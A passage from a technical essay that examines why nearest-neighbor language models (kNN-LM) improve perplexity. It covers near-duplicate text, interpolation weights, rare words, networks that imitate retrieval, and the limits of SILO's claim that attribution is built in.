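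The keys that worked best for Khandelwal and colleagues come from slightly earlier in the network than the final output vector. A plausible reason is that a key containing only the model's prediction would retrieve contexts for which the model already makes the same prediction, so their next words could add little. The better keys seem to keep more information about the text itself.

Expectation and meaning are also hard to separate in these vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from the same table of which words follow which contexts and shows that semantic structure emerges from it, even though the training text has no labels for meaning. The mushroom example from the 2019 paper shows both kinds of similarity. The text to be continued ended in "In age, it", and the closest neighbor ended in "At maturity, it". Of the other three printed neighbors, two ended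 in "It" at the start of a sentence and one in "Additionally, it". All of these passages describe fungi and need a verb next.

### Closeness, word overlap and the size of the gain

In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues sorted every position in the WikiText-103 validation text by how close the top neighbor's vector was to the query, then divided the positions into 20 groups of equal size. The kNN-LM improved on the base model's perplexity most in the groups with the closest neighbors.

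Drozdov and colleagues call this closeness "semantic similarity", but passages with nearly identical wording also have similar vectors, so the sorting by itself cannot separate meaning from wording. To test wording directly, they kept the same neighbors and sorted the positions again by word overlap. They represented the last 32 tokens of each context as a TF-IDF vector, which counts the words, gives rare ones more weight and ignores their order. The pattern was much the same, with the largest gains where query and neighbor had the most words in common. Vector closeness predicted the gain nearly as well as word overlap did.

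The part of speech of the word being predicted matters too, though less clearly. Drozdov and colleagues labeled each word with its part of speech and measured the gain for each category with more than 1,000 occurrences. The base model had the highest perplexity on adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numerals, proper nouns and verbs, and retrieval helped these categories most. Adjectives, for example, had a base perplexity of 105.37 and improved by 16.3 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the validation text as a whole. But every category improved, and none accounted for most of the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues had noticed names and facts among their best examples, but the benefit extends well beyond them. In a corpus of books, retrieval helped adjectives much less, so the ranking of the categories depends on the text.

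### Removing text with long matches

Sorting shows only that gain and overlap are correlated, so Drozdov and colleagues also removed the overlapping text. They searched the datastore for sequences of eight or more words that also occur in the evaluation text, and deleted the entries in a 200-token window centered on each match. They did this for WikiText-103 and PG-19, a collection of books from which they sampled 2,000 for training and the datastore.

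| Evaluation text | Base model | Full datastore | Filtered datastore | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, validation | 17.96 | 16.06 | 17.28 | 64% |
| WikiText-103, test | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 76% |
| PG-19, validation | 60.83 | 52.49 | 53.34 | 10% |
| PG-19, test | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 15% |

About three quarters of the improvement disappeared on the WikiText-103 test set, but most of it remained for the books. Encyclopedia articles repeat one another far more than novels do, and Drozdov and colleagues note that earlier work had found a lot of duplicate text in WikiText-103.

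The filter removes more than its name suggests. Its 200-token window is the length of a long paragraph, and most entries in it don't end in a matching phrase but are just nearby, usually on the same subject. The lost 76 percent of the gain therefore includes the value of related text as well as repeated wording. The filter also misses some repeated wording, since matches of up to seven words stay in the datastore, so some of the remaining gain may still come from shared phrases.

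Nishida and colleagues' re-split of WikiText-103 provides a second comparison. They chose test articles with an unusually high proportion of word sequences that occur only once in the corpus, so the new test text overlaps less with the datastore. With GPT2-XL as the base model, retrieval lowered perplexity by 25 percent on the original test text (from 14.37 to 10.74) and by 9 percent on the new one (from 17.30 to 15.68). This difference is in the same direction as the filter result, but reduced overlap is only part of the reason for it, because the new test text also contains more rare words, which retrieval predicts badly.

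### Why a simple phrase counter gains so little

Although shared wording matters, matching the last few words alone helped much less than the kNN-LM in a test by Khandelwal and colleagues. They mixed their transformer with an n-gram model, which finds every place in a corpus where the last few words of the text occur and counts what came next. This lowered perplexity on the validation text by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the kNN-LM. They concluded that the learned vectors capture more than local matches.

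The position of the matching words explains how both results can hold. In one of the 2019 examples, about Anzac Day, the correct next word is *honour*. The text and its top neighbor share a run of 21 words ending in "gather at memorials in both nations". The text then continues "as well as Turkey, to", and the neighbor continues "and indeed in Turkey, to". An n-gram model matches backward from the missing word, so its match covers only two words, "Turkey, to". The vector search uses the whole passage and gives this neighbor 99.5 percent of the retrieval weight. The filter would delete the entry because the 21-word match lies well within its window.

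The rugby example shows another weakness of phrase counting. The text ends in "a significant impact on the", and one retrieved passage, about the adaptations of a series of games, ends in the same five words. That passage gets less than a millionth of the retrieval weight. The passage with nearly all the weight matches only the last three words, but it is about the same rugby team. An n-gram model would have favored the passage about games. Both passages are followed by the correct word, *development*, so both methods would have been right, but a reader would accept only the rugby passage as a reason for the prediction.

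The results on WikiText-103 are consistent with most of the gain coming from near-copies and closely related passages, which the search finds by their overall content even where the last few words differ. The gain does not come mainly from completing short phrases, because the n-gram model would then have captured it, or from paraphrases, because most of it would then have survived the filter. The results also leave room for a smaller gain from something else, since the kNN-LM with the filtered datastore still improved validation perplexity by 0.68, more than three times as much as the n-gram model did.

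The n-gram result is also weak because the corpus was small and the phrases were short. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that finds the longest ending of the text, however long, that occurs anywhere in its corpus. With a corpus of 360 billion tokens, the model gave the correct next word a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a model limited to five-word sequences. When the matched ending was at least 15 words long, the figure was above 75 percent. Liu and colleagues had first removed documents from the corpus that overlapped too much with the evaluation text.

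Liu and colleagues also compared exact matching with the kNN-LM, using one of the SILO models of Min and colleagues. On Wikipedia text, the kNN-LM lowered the base model's perplexity from about 20 to 14.5, and exact matching lowered it to 11.8. The comparison is uneven because exact matching had a larger corpus, while the kNN-LM datastores held at most 1.2 billion tokens. It does show that exact matching can compete with the kNN-LM when the corpus is large enough. Liu and colleagues found exact matching good at completing common phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name. They attribute the poor recall to using too little context.

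Shared wording also matters in other retrieval models. RETRO retrieves 64-token chunks of text and processes them in extra layers. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared the retrieved text with the chunk that RETRO was about to predict. The improvement from retrieval had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of shared tokens and 0.33 with closeness in meaning, measured by a separate sentence model. They then searched with BM25, the word-matching formula, instead of the sentence model. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with the sentence model and 8.95 with BM25.

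*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) suggests that the kNN-LM might favor surface similarity because it adds retrieval at the top of the network. RETRO uses retrieved text in lower layers, where the network could do more with it, but the paper found that RETRO's gains also came from surface similarity. The position of retrieval is therefore probably not the main cause. A model of any design can easily predict repeated text by copying it.

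### Likeness without long matches

Drozdov and colleagues print three examples from PG-19, a collection of books, that show what else neighbors can share. The kNN-LM retrieved them after the filter had removed the long matches.

| End of the text | Correct word | Top neighbor | Later neighbor with the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "laying his hand" | affectionately | "laying his hand", then *on* | "laying his hand" (11th) |
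| "thronged from pit to" | gallery | "crowded from pit to", then *dome* | "swept alike from stall to" (6th) |
| "I floated down its historic" | stream | "a picturesque and historic", then *French* | "making their way up the majestic" (42nd) |

In the first example, the neighbor with the correct word shares a short phrase with the text. In the second, it shares mainly the pattern "from one part of the theater to another", and in the third, it shares a scene, boats on a river, but almost no words. In all three, the top neighbor ends in the wrong word, although it repeats at least as much of the text's final wording as the neighbor with the correct word does. A display of the top five neighbors would have shown none of the passages that supplied the correct word. Three chosen examples can't establish how common this is, but they show that a passage with a useful similarity to the text may rank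 well down the list.

Neighbors can also share grammar. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* tested this by replacing the usual key vectors with either their averages over the whole sequence or sums of context-independent word vectors. These keys keep much of the meaning but lose most of the word order. In most conditions, retrieval with them left the model no better at recognizing grammatical sentences than it was without retrieval, and sometimes much worse.

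A second experiment compared the effects of structure and similarity. For sentences with rare words, stored sequences that contained the construction being tested helped more than those without it. Sequences ranked by similarity but lacking the construction never did better than randomly chosen sequences that had it. For this task, then, a neighbor on the right subject helps little if its sentence has a different structure. The paper cautions that averaging does not remove all information about structure, so the comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

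How often neighbors share a construction depends on the base model. With GPT2-XL, between 70 and 74 percent of the 16 nearest neighbors of a sentence with a relative clause also contained one. With a small model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech, subtitles and similar text, 9 to 15 percent did. The small model may have represented the construction poorly, or its datastore may have held few examples. Either way, a reader shown the small model's neighbors would mostly see sentences without the construction the test depends on.

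Subject matter also helps predict whether a neighbor's next word is correct, beyond what vector distance captures. In *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) compared neighbors at the same distance from the query on WikiText-103. Neighbors from an article in the same category as the text being continued, such as another article about a musician, were right more often. In Java source code, by contrast, neighbors from the same project were already much closer than others, so distance reflected their origin fairly well.

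Xu, He and colleagues also found that accuracy on WikiText-103 did not always rise as the distance approached zero. Even a nearly perfect match could be followed by a different word, because many contexts have several reasonable continuations. Nishida and colleagues found that for tokens that occur fewer than ten times in a datastore, the nearest other entry usually has a different next token. Closer contexts are more likely to have the same next word, but even a neighbor that fits the sentence perfectly may supply the wrong name or date.

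### Letting similarity set the retrieval weight

The original kNN-LM makes little use of how close its neighbors are overall, because the softmax depends only on the differences between their distances. The three neighbors in the "so long and thanks for" example, at distances 1, 2 and 3, would have the same weights at distances 101, 102 and 103. With a fixed λ, retrieval has the same influence on the prediction whether the search found a near-copy or nothing relevant.

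Drozdov and colleagues correct this by making λ depend on the similarity of the top neighbor. They sort the validation positions by that similarity, divide them into 32 equal groups, and choose the best λ for each group from values between 0.05 and 0.95. At test time, the model uses the λ of the group that matches the current top neighbor's similarity. This lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50 with the same datastore and neighbors. The researchers contrast their method with an earlier one that set λ from the query alone, without checking whether the search had succeeded.

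The changing λ gives someone reading the neighbors as an explanation more information than a fixed one would. At λ = 0.05, retrieval can overturn the base model's first choice only if that choice leads by less than about 5 percentage points. At 0.5 or more, it can overturn almost any lead. Showing λ beside the passages would therefore let the reader see when they could hardly have affected the prediction. But each λ is an average over thousands of positions with similarly close neighbors, so a high value means that such neighbors usually help, and the one displayed may be an exception.

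In *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the weight given to retrieval with a formula instead of groups. They divide the distance of the nearest neighbor by that of the farthest one retrieved. A ratio near 1 means that no neighbor stands out, so the formula shifts weight to the base model, while a low ratio shifts weight to retrieval. Doubling every distance would not change the ratio, because it measures how close the nearest neighbor is compared with the others. The method of Drozdov and colleagues instead responds to how close the nearest neighbor is in itself.

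Adapting λ also shortens the list of passages that a good prediction requires. Drozdov and colleagues tried different numbers of neighbors and set λ either by vector similarity or by TF-IDF word overlap, with these perplexities on the validation text:

| Neighbors | Fixed λ | λ set by vector similarity | λ set by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.10 | 16.63 | 16.38 |
| 8 | 16.66 | 16.19 | 16.06 |
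| 64 | 16.31 | 15.90 | 15.87 |
| 1,024 | 16.06 | 15.72 | 15.76 |

Eight neighbors with λ set by word overlap did as well as 1,024 neighbors with a fixed λ. Word overlap worked better than vector similarity for short lists of neighbors, and slightly worse only for the longest lists. A person can read eight passages and see which words they share with the text being continued, but can't check the distance between two vectors of 1,024 numbers by eye.

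On WikiText-103, however, the advantage of adapting λ by vector similarity depends on the repeated text. With the filtered datastore, adapting λ lowered test perplexity only from 18.05 to 18.03. On the books it still helped a little, lowering perplexity from 43.93 to 43.58 before filtering and from 44.97 to 44.78 after. Much of the similarity score's usefulness on WikiText-103 evidently came from long matches, and without them it was almost no help in deciding when to trust the neighbors.

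## Whether the improvement comes from the stored text

In the *Carmen* example, retrieved passages supplied 55 percent of the probability of one word, but that does not explain why a kNN-LM predicts better than its base model on average. To tell whether the improvement comes from the stored text, we need to know how well the model would have done with something else in place of the datastore. Researchers have tried several substitutes, including a network that memorized the training text and a network that imitates the retrieval distribution without searching.

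When the datastore holds text that the base model never saw, the new text is the obvious source of the improvement. Khandelwal and colleagues created this situation by giving a Wikipedia model a datastore of books. The improvement is harder to explain in their main experiment, where validation perplexity fell by 1.9 even though the datastore held only the base model's own training text.

### The memory hypothesis

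Khandelwal and colleagues proposed that a datastore is a better place than a network's parameters to keep rare patterns. When they looked at cases where retrieval did much better than the base model, they mostly found facts, names and near-duplicates of training sentences. Because the datastore keeps a copy of such text, the network only has to recognize a similar context, rather than store the text in parameters that also serve every other prediction.

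"Generalization through Memorization" tests whether a large enough network could memorize the text just as well, by training the same transformer without dropout. Dropout discourages memorization by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Without it, the training loss fell to zero, so the network predicted every token of its training text perfectly. On validation text, its perplexity was 28.59, far worse than the original model's 17.96. Mixing the two models' predictions improved on the original model's perplexity by only 0.1.

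Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that a transformer is good at learning which contexts are similar and has enough capacity to memorize its training text, but that memorizing makes it worse at judging similarity. A datastore avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged.

Xu and colleagues ran a more extreme version. They took a trained model and continued training it without dropout for 92 and then 129 more passes through the text. The resulting networks had perplexities of about 1,700 and 9,000 on their own, and mixing either with the base model lowered the base model's perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against memorization as the explanation, while Khandelwal and colleagues had used nearly the same result to argue for explicit memory. The two readings are compatible, because memorized text is of little use without a good way to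 decide which piece applies. These experiments don't separate the value of the text from the value of the vectors used to find it.

### The datastore as a very large output layer

Xu and colleagues separated the two by writing the base model and the retrieval component in the same form. The last layer of an ordinary language model has one vector for each word in the vocabulary. It scores a word by taking the inner product of that vector and the context vector, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Retrieval does something similar, because every key in the datastore belongs to the word that followed it. The datastore therefore works like an output layer with thousands of vectors per word:

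p = (1 − λ) · softmax(W · h) + λ · M · softmax(top-k(D ⊗ q) ÷ τ)

Here W contains one vector per word, and h is the network's final output vector. D contains all the datastore keys, q is the query, and ⊗ is any measure of similarity, such as the inner product or negative squared distance. The top-k step keeps only the k most similar keys, τ is the temperature, and M adds up the weights of keys that have the same next word.

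Xu and colleagues trained a base model of 268 million parameters on WikiText-103 with a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens. Its datastore had nearly 150 million keys, roughly 5,000 times as many vectors as the output layer. They could change one part of the formula at a time. The results below all use the inner product.

| Added to the base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| nothing | 21.75 |
| datastore, with keys from just before the last feed-forward network | 19.10 |
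| datastore, with keys from the final output vector | 21.10 |
| one trained vector per word, applied just before the last feed-forward network | 20.35 |
| one trained vector per word, applied to the final output vector | 20.69 |

With squared distance, as in the original kNN-LM, the best datastore result was 19.17.

Xu and colleagues got 20.35 by replacing the datastore with a matrix of one random vector per word, then training that matrix on the same text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. On its own, the matrix had a perplexity of 22.58, worse than the base model's. Mixed with the base model, it provided 55 percent of the improvement that retrieval gave, by their calculation, without any stored passages.

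Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the network's internal state twice. The vector before the last feed-forward network probably keeps some information that the final output vector loses, so predictions from the two vectors have different errors, and mixing the predictions cancels some of them. The datastore result is consistent with this, since the same stored text gave only a quarter of the improvement when the keys came from the final output vector.

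Adding more trained vectors did not produce the rest of the improvement. Xu and colleagues tried up to nine per word, and none of these versions beat the single vector. But when they increased the size of the datastore, perplexity fell almost in a straight line, and it was still falling when they went from 90 percent of the entries to all of them. Individual entries evidently provide something that a few trained vectors per word do not.

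### Proposed reasons for the rest of the gain

Xu and colleagues suspected that the remaining advantage came from the softmax bottleneck. A vector of 1,024 numbers passed through a fixed output layer cannot produce every possible distribution over 33,000 words, whereas a datastore is less constrained. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. They kept the output layer fixed and, at each position in the text, searched for the context vector that brought its prediction closest to the kNN-LM's. The resulting predictions had a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the kNN-LM and 20.13 for the base model. The output layer can therefore express the better predictions, but the rest of the network does not compute the vectors needed to produce them.

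Chiang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is over-specification, meaning that training text often states a fact together with irrelevant details. Their example is "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive", where leaving the party has nothing to do with the danger. A model that learns the two together may fail to predict the conclusion when the irrelevant detail is missing.

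The test used 500 invented villagers with one to five children each. Every training sentence named a villager, added an irrelevant description and named a child. The test sentences left out the description. A fine-tuned GPT-2 XL gave the children's names much less probability than a model that had learned the facts would give them, and adding a datastore of the training sentences helped. Mistral 7B behaved similarly. The memory hypothesis looks strong here, because a stored sentence about the right villager contains the fact that the base model failed to use.

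But Chiang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each datastore value from its key. When mixed with the base model, this network lowered perplexity on the villagers from 19.66 to 10.76, while retrieval lowered it only to 17.69. On WikiText-103, the network gave about 45 percent of retrieval's improvement with less than 4 percent of the storage. So a model can benefit from the stored sentences without looking any of them up, even when they contain the missing fact. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the reason retrieval helps "remains not fully clear".

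Retrieval adds something that another copy of the model does not, so it doesn't help only because averaging any two good predictors tends to help. Xu and colleagues trained a second copy of their base model from a different random starting point and mixed the two, which gave a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than retrieval. However, three such models and a datastore together predicted considerably better than four such models.

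Xu and colleagues also tried using the neighbors only to choose which words could receive probability, ignoring the neighbors' distances. This lowered perplexity by at most 0.5. The list of retrieved words therefore helps by itself, but most of the benefit depends on weighting those words by distance.

### Approximate search and temperature

Xu and colleagues also replaced the approximate choice of neighbors and the compressed distances in the search with exact calculations. At a temperature of 1, this made the results worse.

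| Neighbors | Distances | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| approximate | approximate | 19.17 |
| approximate | exact | 19.67 |
| exact | exact | 19.74 |

They suggest that an exact search fits the training text too closely, since the datastore and the base model share that text, and that a little noise from an approximate search prevents this. Their analysis of individual words gives the idea some support. Approximate neighbors worked better for longer words and words that appear in many different contexts, while exact neighbors worked better for easily predicted words such as *Francisco*, which nearly always follows *San*.

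The effect of exact distances depends on the temperature. When Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature separately for each setting, exact distances did better than approximate ones with the full datastore but worse with 5 percent of its entries. Only the small advantage of approximate neighbors held in both cases. In some settings, tuning the temperature instead of leaving it at 1 improved perplexity by up to 3.7 percent, more than the 2.6 percent they attribute to approximate search. Khandelwal and colleagues had found exact distances better at a temperature of 1, but they apparently also switched from plain to squared distances, which changes how fast the weights fall off.

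A list of neighbors correctly shows which entries the calculation used, but the first passage on it may not be the most similar one in the collection. Replacing the approximate search with an exact one would ensure that the list always showed the closest passages, but it might make the predictions slightly worse.

### What an average shows about one prediction

The passage about Mahler supplied 32 percent of the probability of *Carmen* in the kNN-LM, and none of the replacement experiments changes this or any other contribution share. The experiments concern whether a system without the passage would also have made *Carmen* more likely. If so, the kNN-LM reached its better prediction through the passage, but the improvement did not require storing it.

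Averages can't show whether the stored text improved the prediction of a particular word, but a result from Xu and colleagues suggests that words differ. For each token, they used whichever prediction gave the correct word more probability, the base model's or the added component's. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the correct word in advance. The resulting best-case perplexity was 14.08 with the datastore and 16.95 with one trained vector per word. Where the datastore helps, it can evidently help much more than the trained vectors do. The near-copy of the Anzac Day passage is probably an example, because the trained alternative uses the same vector for *honour* in every context.

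The trained vectors learned from the same text that fills the datastore, so the text still matters. Their success shows that a model can get much of the improvement from general patterns across the whole text that no single passage contains. A list of neighbors, however, divides all of retrieval's contribution among particular passages.

The published percentages cannot be used to split the improvement into a part that needs particular passages and a part that does not. Removing text around long matches eliminated about three quarters of the kNN-LM's improvement on the WikiText-103 test set, while the trained vectors recovered about half of the improvement with no datastore. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, and they come from different base models. Near-copies and trained vectors presumably help with some of the same words, so either can partly replace the other.

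Retrieval improves stronger base models less, so there is less improvement to explain. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the perplexity of an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by 19 percent, from 18.25 to 14.84, but that of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large by only 8 percent, from 10.56 to 9.76.

### Rare words

Nishida and colleagues found that retrieval usually makes predictions of rare words worse, whereas it should improve them if a datastore helps by storing rare things. Retrieval gave words with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences in the datastore a lower average probability than GPT2-XL did alone, and the difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. The pattern was the same when they counted occurrences in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Changing the number of neighbors did not remove the drop in probability, and raising the temperature made it worse.

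For four words, they also reported how often at least one of the 1,024 neighbors ended in the correct word, which they call the hit rate:

| Word | Occurrences in datastore | Average p_kNN | Average p_LM | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

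The search missed *FreeBSD* in 48 percent of cases, so the neighbors' contribution share in those cases was zero. Even when the search found it, retrieval gave it a probability of only about 0.056 on average (0.029 divided by 0.52). The datastore has only six entries for *FreeBSD*, so at least 1,018 of the 1,024 neighbors must end in something else. At the temperature of 10 that Nishida and colleagues used, many of those neighbors keep a noticeable weight.

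They found three reasons why the search misses rare words. First, the keys for a rare word are spread less evenly around their center than those for a common word. Second, the entry closest to a rare word's entry usually has a different next word. Third, compression distorts the keys for rare words more than those for common words. A kNN-LM typically compresses keys with product quantization, which cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest one from a small set of standard pieces.

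The evidence about compression is weak. Nishida and colleagues found a correlation across words of only −0.20 between compression error and retrieval's advantage over the base model, so compression can account for little of the difference between words. The compression explanation also fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' finding that longer words, which tend to be rarer, did better with approximate neighbors than with exact ones. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of search directly, while the correlation may arise because rare words are hard to retrieve for other reasons.

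### How averages can hide gains

Nishida and colleagues point out that they compared arithmetic means of probabilities, while perplexity depends on the geometric mean. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose a rare word occurs twice in a test text, with these invented probabilities:

| | First occurrence | Second occurrence | Arithmetic mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 40.8 |
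| Retrieval alone | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | infinite |
| Mixture, λ = 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.25 | 6.6 |

Retrieval is three times worse than the base model when measured by the arithmetic mean, and it lowers the mixture's score. But the mixture is about six times better than the base model when measured by perplexity. The results differ because the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the occurrences that the base model already predicts well, while perplexity heavily penalizes those it predicts badly.

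Mixing also limits the damage retrieval can do. A complete miss multiplies the correct word's probability by 0.75, while a success can multiply it by a much larger number. In the Anzac Day example, retrieval raised the probability of *honour* from 0.025 to 0.268, nearly elevenfold. That one gain offsets the effect of eight complete misses on perplexity. Retrieval could therefore lower the probability of a rare word most of the time and still improve perplexity on it. Nishida and colleagues show that retrieval is unreliable for rare words, but they don't show whether it improves or worsens overall perplexity on them.

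They also note that their base model had never trained on Wikipedia, because GPT-2's developers had excluded it, so the datastore held text that was new to the model. A kNN-LM usually helps most in this setting, but the main 2019 experiment used a different one, which they leave to future work. They add that they counted GPT-2's tokens, which can be parts of words, so the results may not carry over exactly to whole words and phrases.

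### Rare contexts and rare facts

The two groups might both be right if retrieval helps with rare contexts but not with rare next words. In the examples that Khandelwal and colleagues print, the next word is often a common one, such as *development* or *1998*, that follows an unusual passage. Nishida and colleagues checked this explanation by grouping positions according to how often the last one to five tokens of the context occur in the datastore. Retrieval and the base model followed similar trends across these groups, and retrieval had no special advantage in rare contexts.

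Their measure probably misses the kind of rarity that Khandelwal and colleagues had in mind. In the rugby example, the last three words before the prediction are "impact on the", a common phrase, but the paragraph leading up to them is unusual. In the U2 example, the model has to predict the year the PopMart Tour ended. The year is a common token, but its connection to the tour is rare. A fact can be rare even if every word in it is common, so counting how often the context's last words or the next word occur would not detect this kind of rarity.

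*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* reports that, in grammar tests, retrieval raised the accuracy of its small model trained on child-directed speech by 14 percentage points on sentences with rare content words (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 16.6). On sentences with common words, accuracy changed by −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Retrieval also raised GPT2-XL's accuracy on relative clauses with rare words from 41 to 70 percent, still well below the 95 percent the model reached with common words.

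This does not contradict the results of Nishida and colleagues. Each grammar test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that shares most of its words, so a model can give the grammatical sentence a higher probability without predicting the rare words well. Retrieval can therefore help a model handle sentences with rare words even if retrieval seldom makes those words more likely. The grammar results are less useful for judging whether a datastore helps a model recall names and facts.

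*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes examples in which retrieval also helps predict a rare next word. In a list of actors ending in "Derek", retrieval gave *Jacobi* a probability of 9.4 percent, compared with 0.12 percent from the base model. For the year in which the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, retrieval gave *1906* 41 percent, compared with 1.6 percent. But for the ordinary word *on* in "a guest-starring role on the television series", retrieval gave 8 percent and the base model gave 46 percent. These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that retrieval helps when the datastore contains a passage that determines the next word and the search finds it. Both conditions fail more often for rare words, because there are fewer such passages and their keys are harder to find.

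### Networks that imitate retrieval

Cao and colleagues also trained a network to replace the datastore. They first ran the nearest-neighbor search for every position in the training text, excluding that position's own entry, and saved the resulting distributions. They then trained a transformer with 124 million parameters to match the saved distribution and to predict the actual next word, giving the two objectives equal weight. The trained system runs without a datastore or a search. The network reads the same text as the base model, and a weighted average combines their predictions, as in a kNN-LM.

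| Added to the base model | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| datastore | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| small network with ordinary training on WikiText-103 | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| small network trained to imitate retrieval | 13.36 | 10.93 |

The network that imitates the search had a lower perplexity than the search itself. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because Cao and colleagues tuned the network's weight (0.80 for GPT2-small and 0.55 for GPT2-XL) but fixed the datastore's retrieval weight at 0.25. Comparing the two small networks is fairer, because they had the same size and training text and differed only in their objectives.

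That comparison suggests that the retrieval distributions contain information that ordinary training does not extract from the same text. Ordinary training presents one correct word at each position, while the retrieval distributions also show which words followed similar contexts elsewhere. Their benefit seems to come from retrieval, not merely from spreading probability over several words. When Xu and colleagues trained a fresh model on the base model's own distributions, mixing it in did not help. The neighbors are evidently useful for training, but a network that has learned from them can provide the improvement without them.

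Other work has extended the approach to larger models and other tasks. *MLP Memory* replaces about 40 terabytes of keys with a 4-gigabyte network. The network raised Mistral 7B's average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.1 to 36.1, while a kNN-LM using the same Wikipedia text reached 32.6. *Memory Decoder at Scale* trains imitating networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters. It also repeats the comparison with ordinary training, using a base model and added networks of 1.7 billion parameters each. The imitating network scored 23.2 on a biology benchmark, and the ordinarily trained one scored 13.0. Their scores on a law benchmark were much closer, at 30.8 and 29.1.

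*Memory Decoder at Scale* also measured how closely the network imitates the retrieval distribution. On 1,024 samples of biology text, the two had the same most likely word 87 percent of the time, and on average about 8 percent of the probability would have to be moved to make them identical. Most of the errors occurred where the neighbors had different next words and the retrieval distribution was spread out. The samples came from the text used to train the network, so agreement on new text could be lower.

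The imitating network's contribution cannot be divided among passages, and this is the difference that matters for explanation. One can still calculate what share of a word's probability came from the network as a whole, but the stored passages have become parameters, like those of the base model. *Memory Decoder at Scale* says that its method provides "stronger traceability to its training data". Its evidence is that, given the start of a training example, the network reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for a network with ordinary training. This shows that one can extract more of the training text from the network, but it does not identify which passages influenced a new prediction.

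A developer could run the old search alongside such a network and print the neighbors beside each word. The display might look just like a kNN-LM's and be equally convincing to readers. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful, because the network would make the same prediction if the search returned nothing. In 13 percent of the biology samples, the printed neighbors would have supported a different word from the one the network predicted.

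## The claim that attribution is built in

A kNN-LM uses its retrieved neighbors to compute its predictions, unlike a network that imitates retrieval, whose predictions don't depend on the passages shown beside them. Min and colleagues built SILO around this property. They argue that a model with a datastore has attribution built in, because anyone can see which stored passages contributed to a prediction. They also argue that deleting a text from the datastore guarantees it won't contribute to later predictions.

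Min and colleagues designed SILO to reduce legal risk. Several authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over models trained on their books, and developers cannot easily remove a book from trained parameters. The team therefore trained SILO's parameters on public-domain and permissively licensed text, about 100 billion tokens in the main version, and put copyrighted books, news and private e-mail only in datastores. They expect this separation to strengthen a fair use defense under United States copyright law and to help with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people have their data erased. They also suggest that owners might allow their text to be stored but not used for training, and might be paid whenever it contributes to a prediction.

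### Four premises

The argument for attribution takes Min and colleagues one sentence: the contributing elements are "transparent", so the attributions are "inherent". As an argument about what explains a prediction, it needs four premises:

1. A program can list the datastore entries that entered the prediction.
2. The contributions of those entries add up to a known amount.
3. Nothing outside the list helped to cause the prediction.
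4. A person can learn what they need from the list.

A program can list the entries if the developer records which document each one came from. The contributions also add up in a kNN-LM, by the formula for contribution shares. SILO computes distances from compressed vectors and discards the originals, which reduces the disk space to less than 2 percent of what it was. The shares are still exact for the system that made the prediction, although the original vectors would have given somewhat different weights.

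Min and colleagues make the same claim for in-context retrieval, where it is weaker. No part of the output probability is assigned to the retrieved passage there, so "inherent attribution" means only a record of what the model received.

### What the list leaves out

The most obvious omission is the base model's share of the prediction, which in SILO depends on the kind of text. The paper's formula attaches λ to the base model, but the tuned values make sense only as retrieval weights, because they are highest where retrieval helped most. They are 0.7 for news and clinical notes, compared with 0.2 for copyrighted books and computer code. On that reading, the base model has four times the weight of the neighbors when SILO continues a book, and retrieval can change the base model's top prediction only where that prediction leads by less than 25 percentage points.

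A defender of SILO can reply that a program can print the base model's share of the probability beside the list, and that the base model was trained only on low-risk text. No copyrighted novel went into its parameters, so no novelist goes uncredited. This is a good reply to the novelist, but it does little to explain why the model predicted a particular word, because it traces most of the probability only to a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

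Min and colleagues' treatment of one kind of license suggests that they see this limit too. Creative Commons attribution licenses let anyone who credits a text's creator use the text. Min and colleagues left such text out of the training data in their main experiments because it is unclear what giving credit would mean for a language model. They note that, on one interpretation, every output would need a complete list of the sources that contributed highly to it. A model whose attribution covered its parameters could supply that list.

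The list also doesn't explain the neighbors' distances, which depend on the encoder, the network that computes the keys and the query. In a kNN-LM, the encoder is usually the base model.

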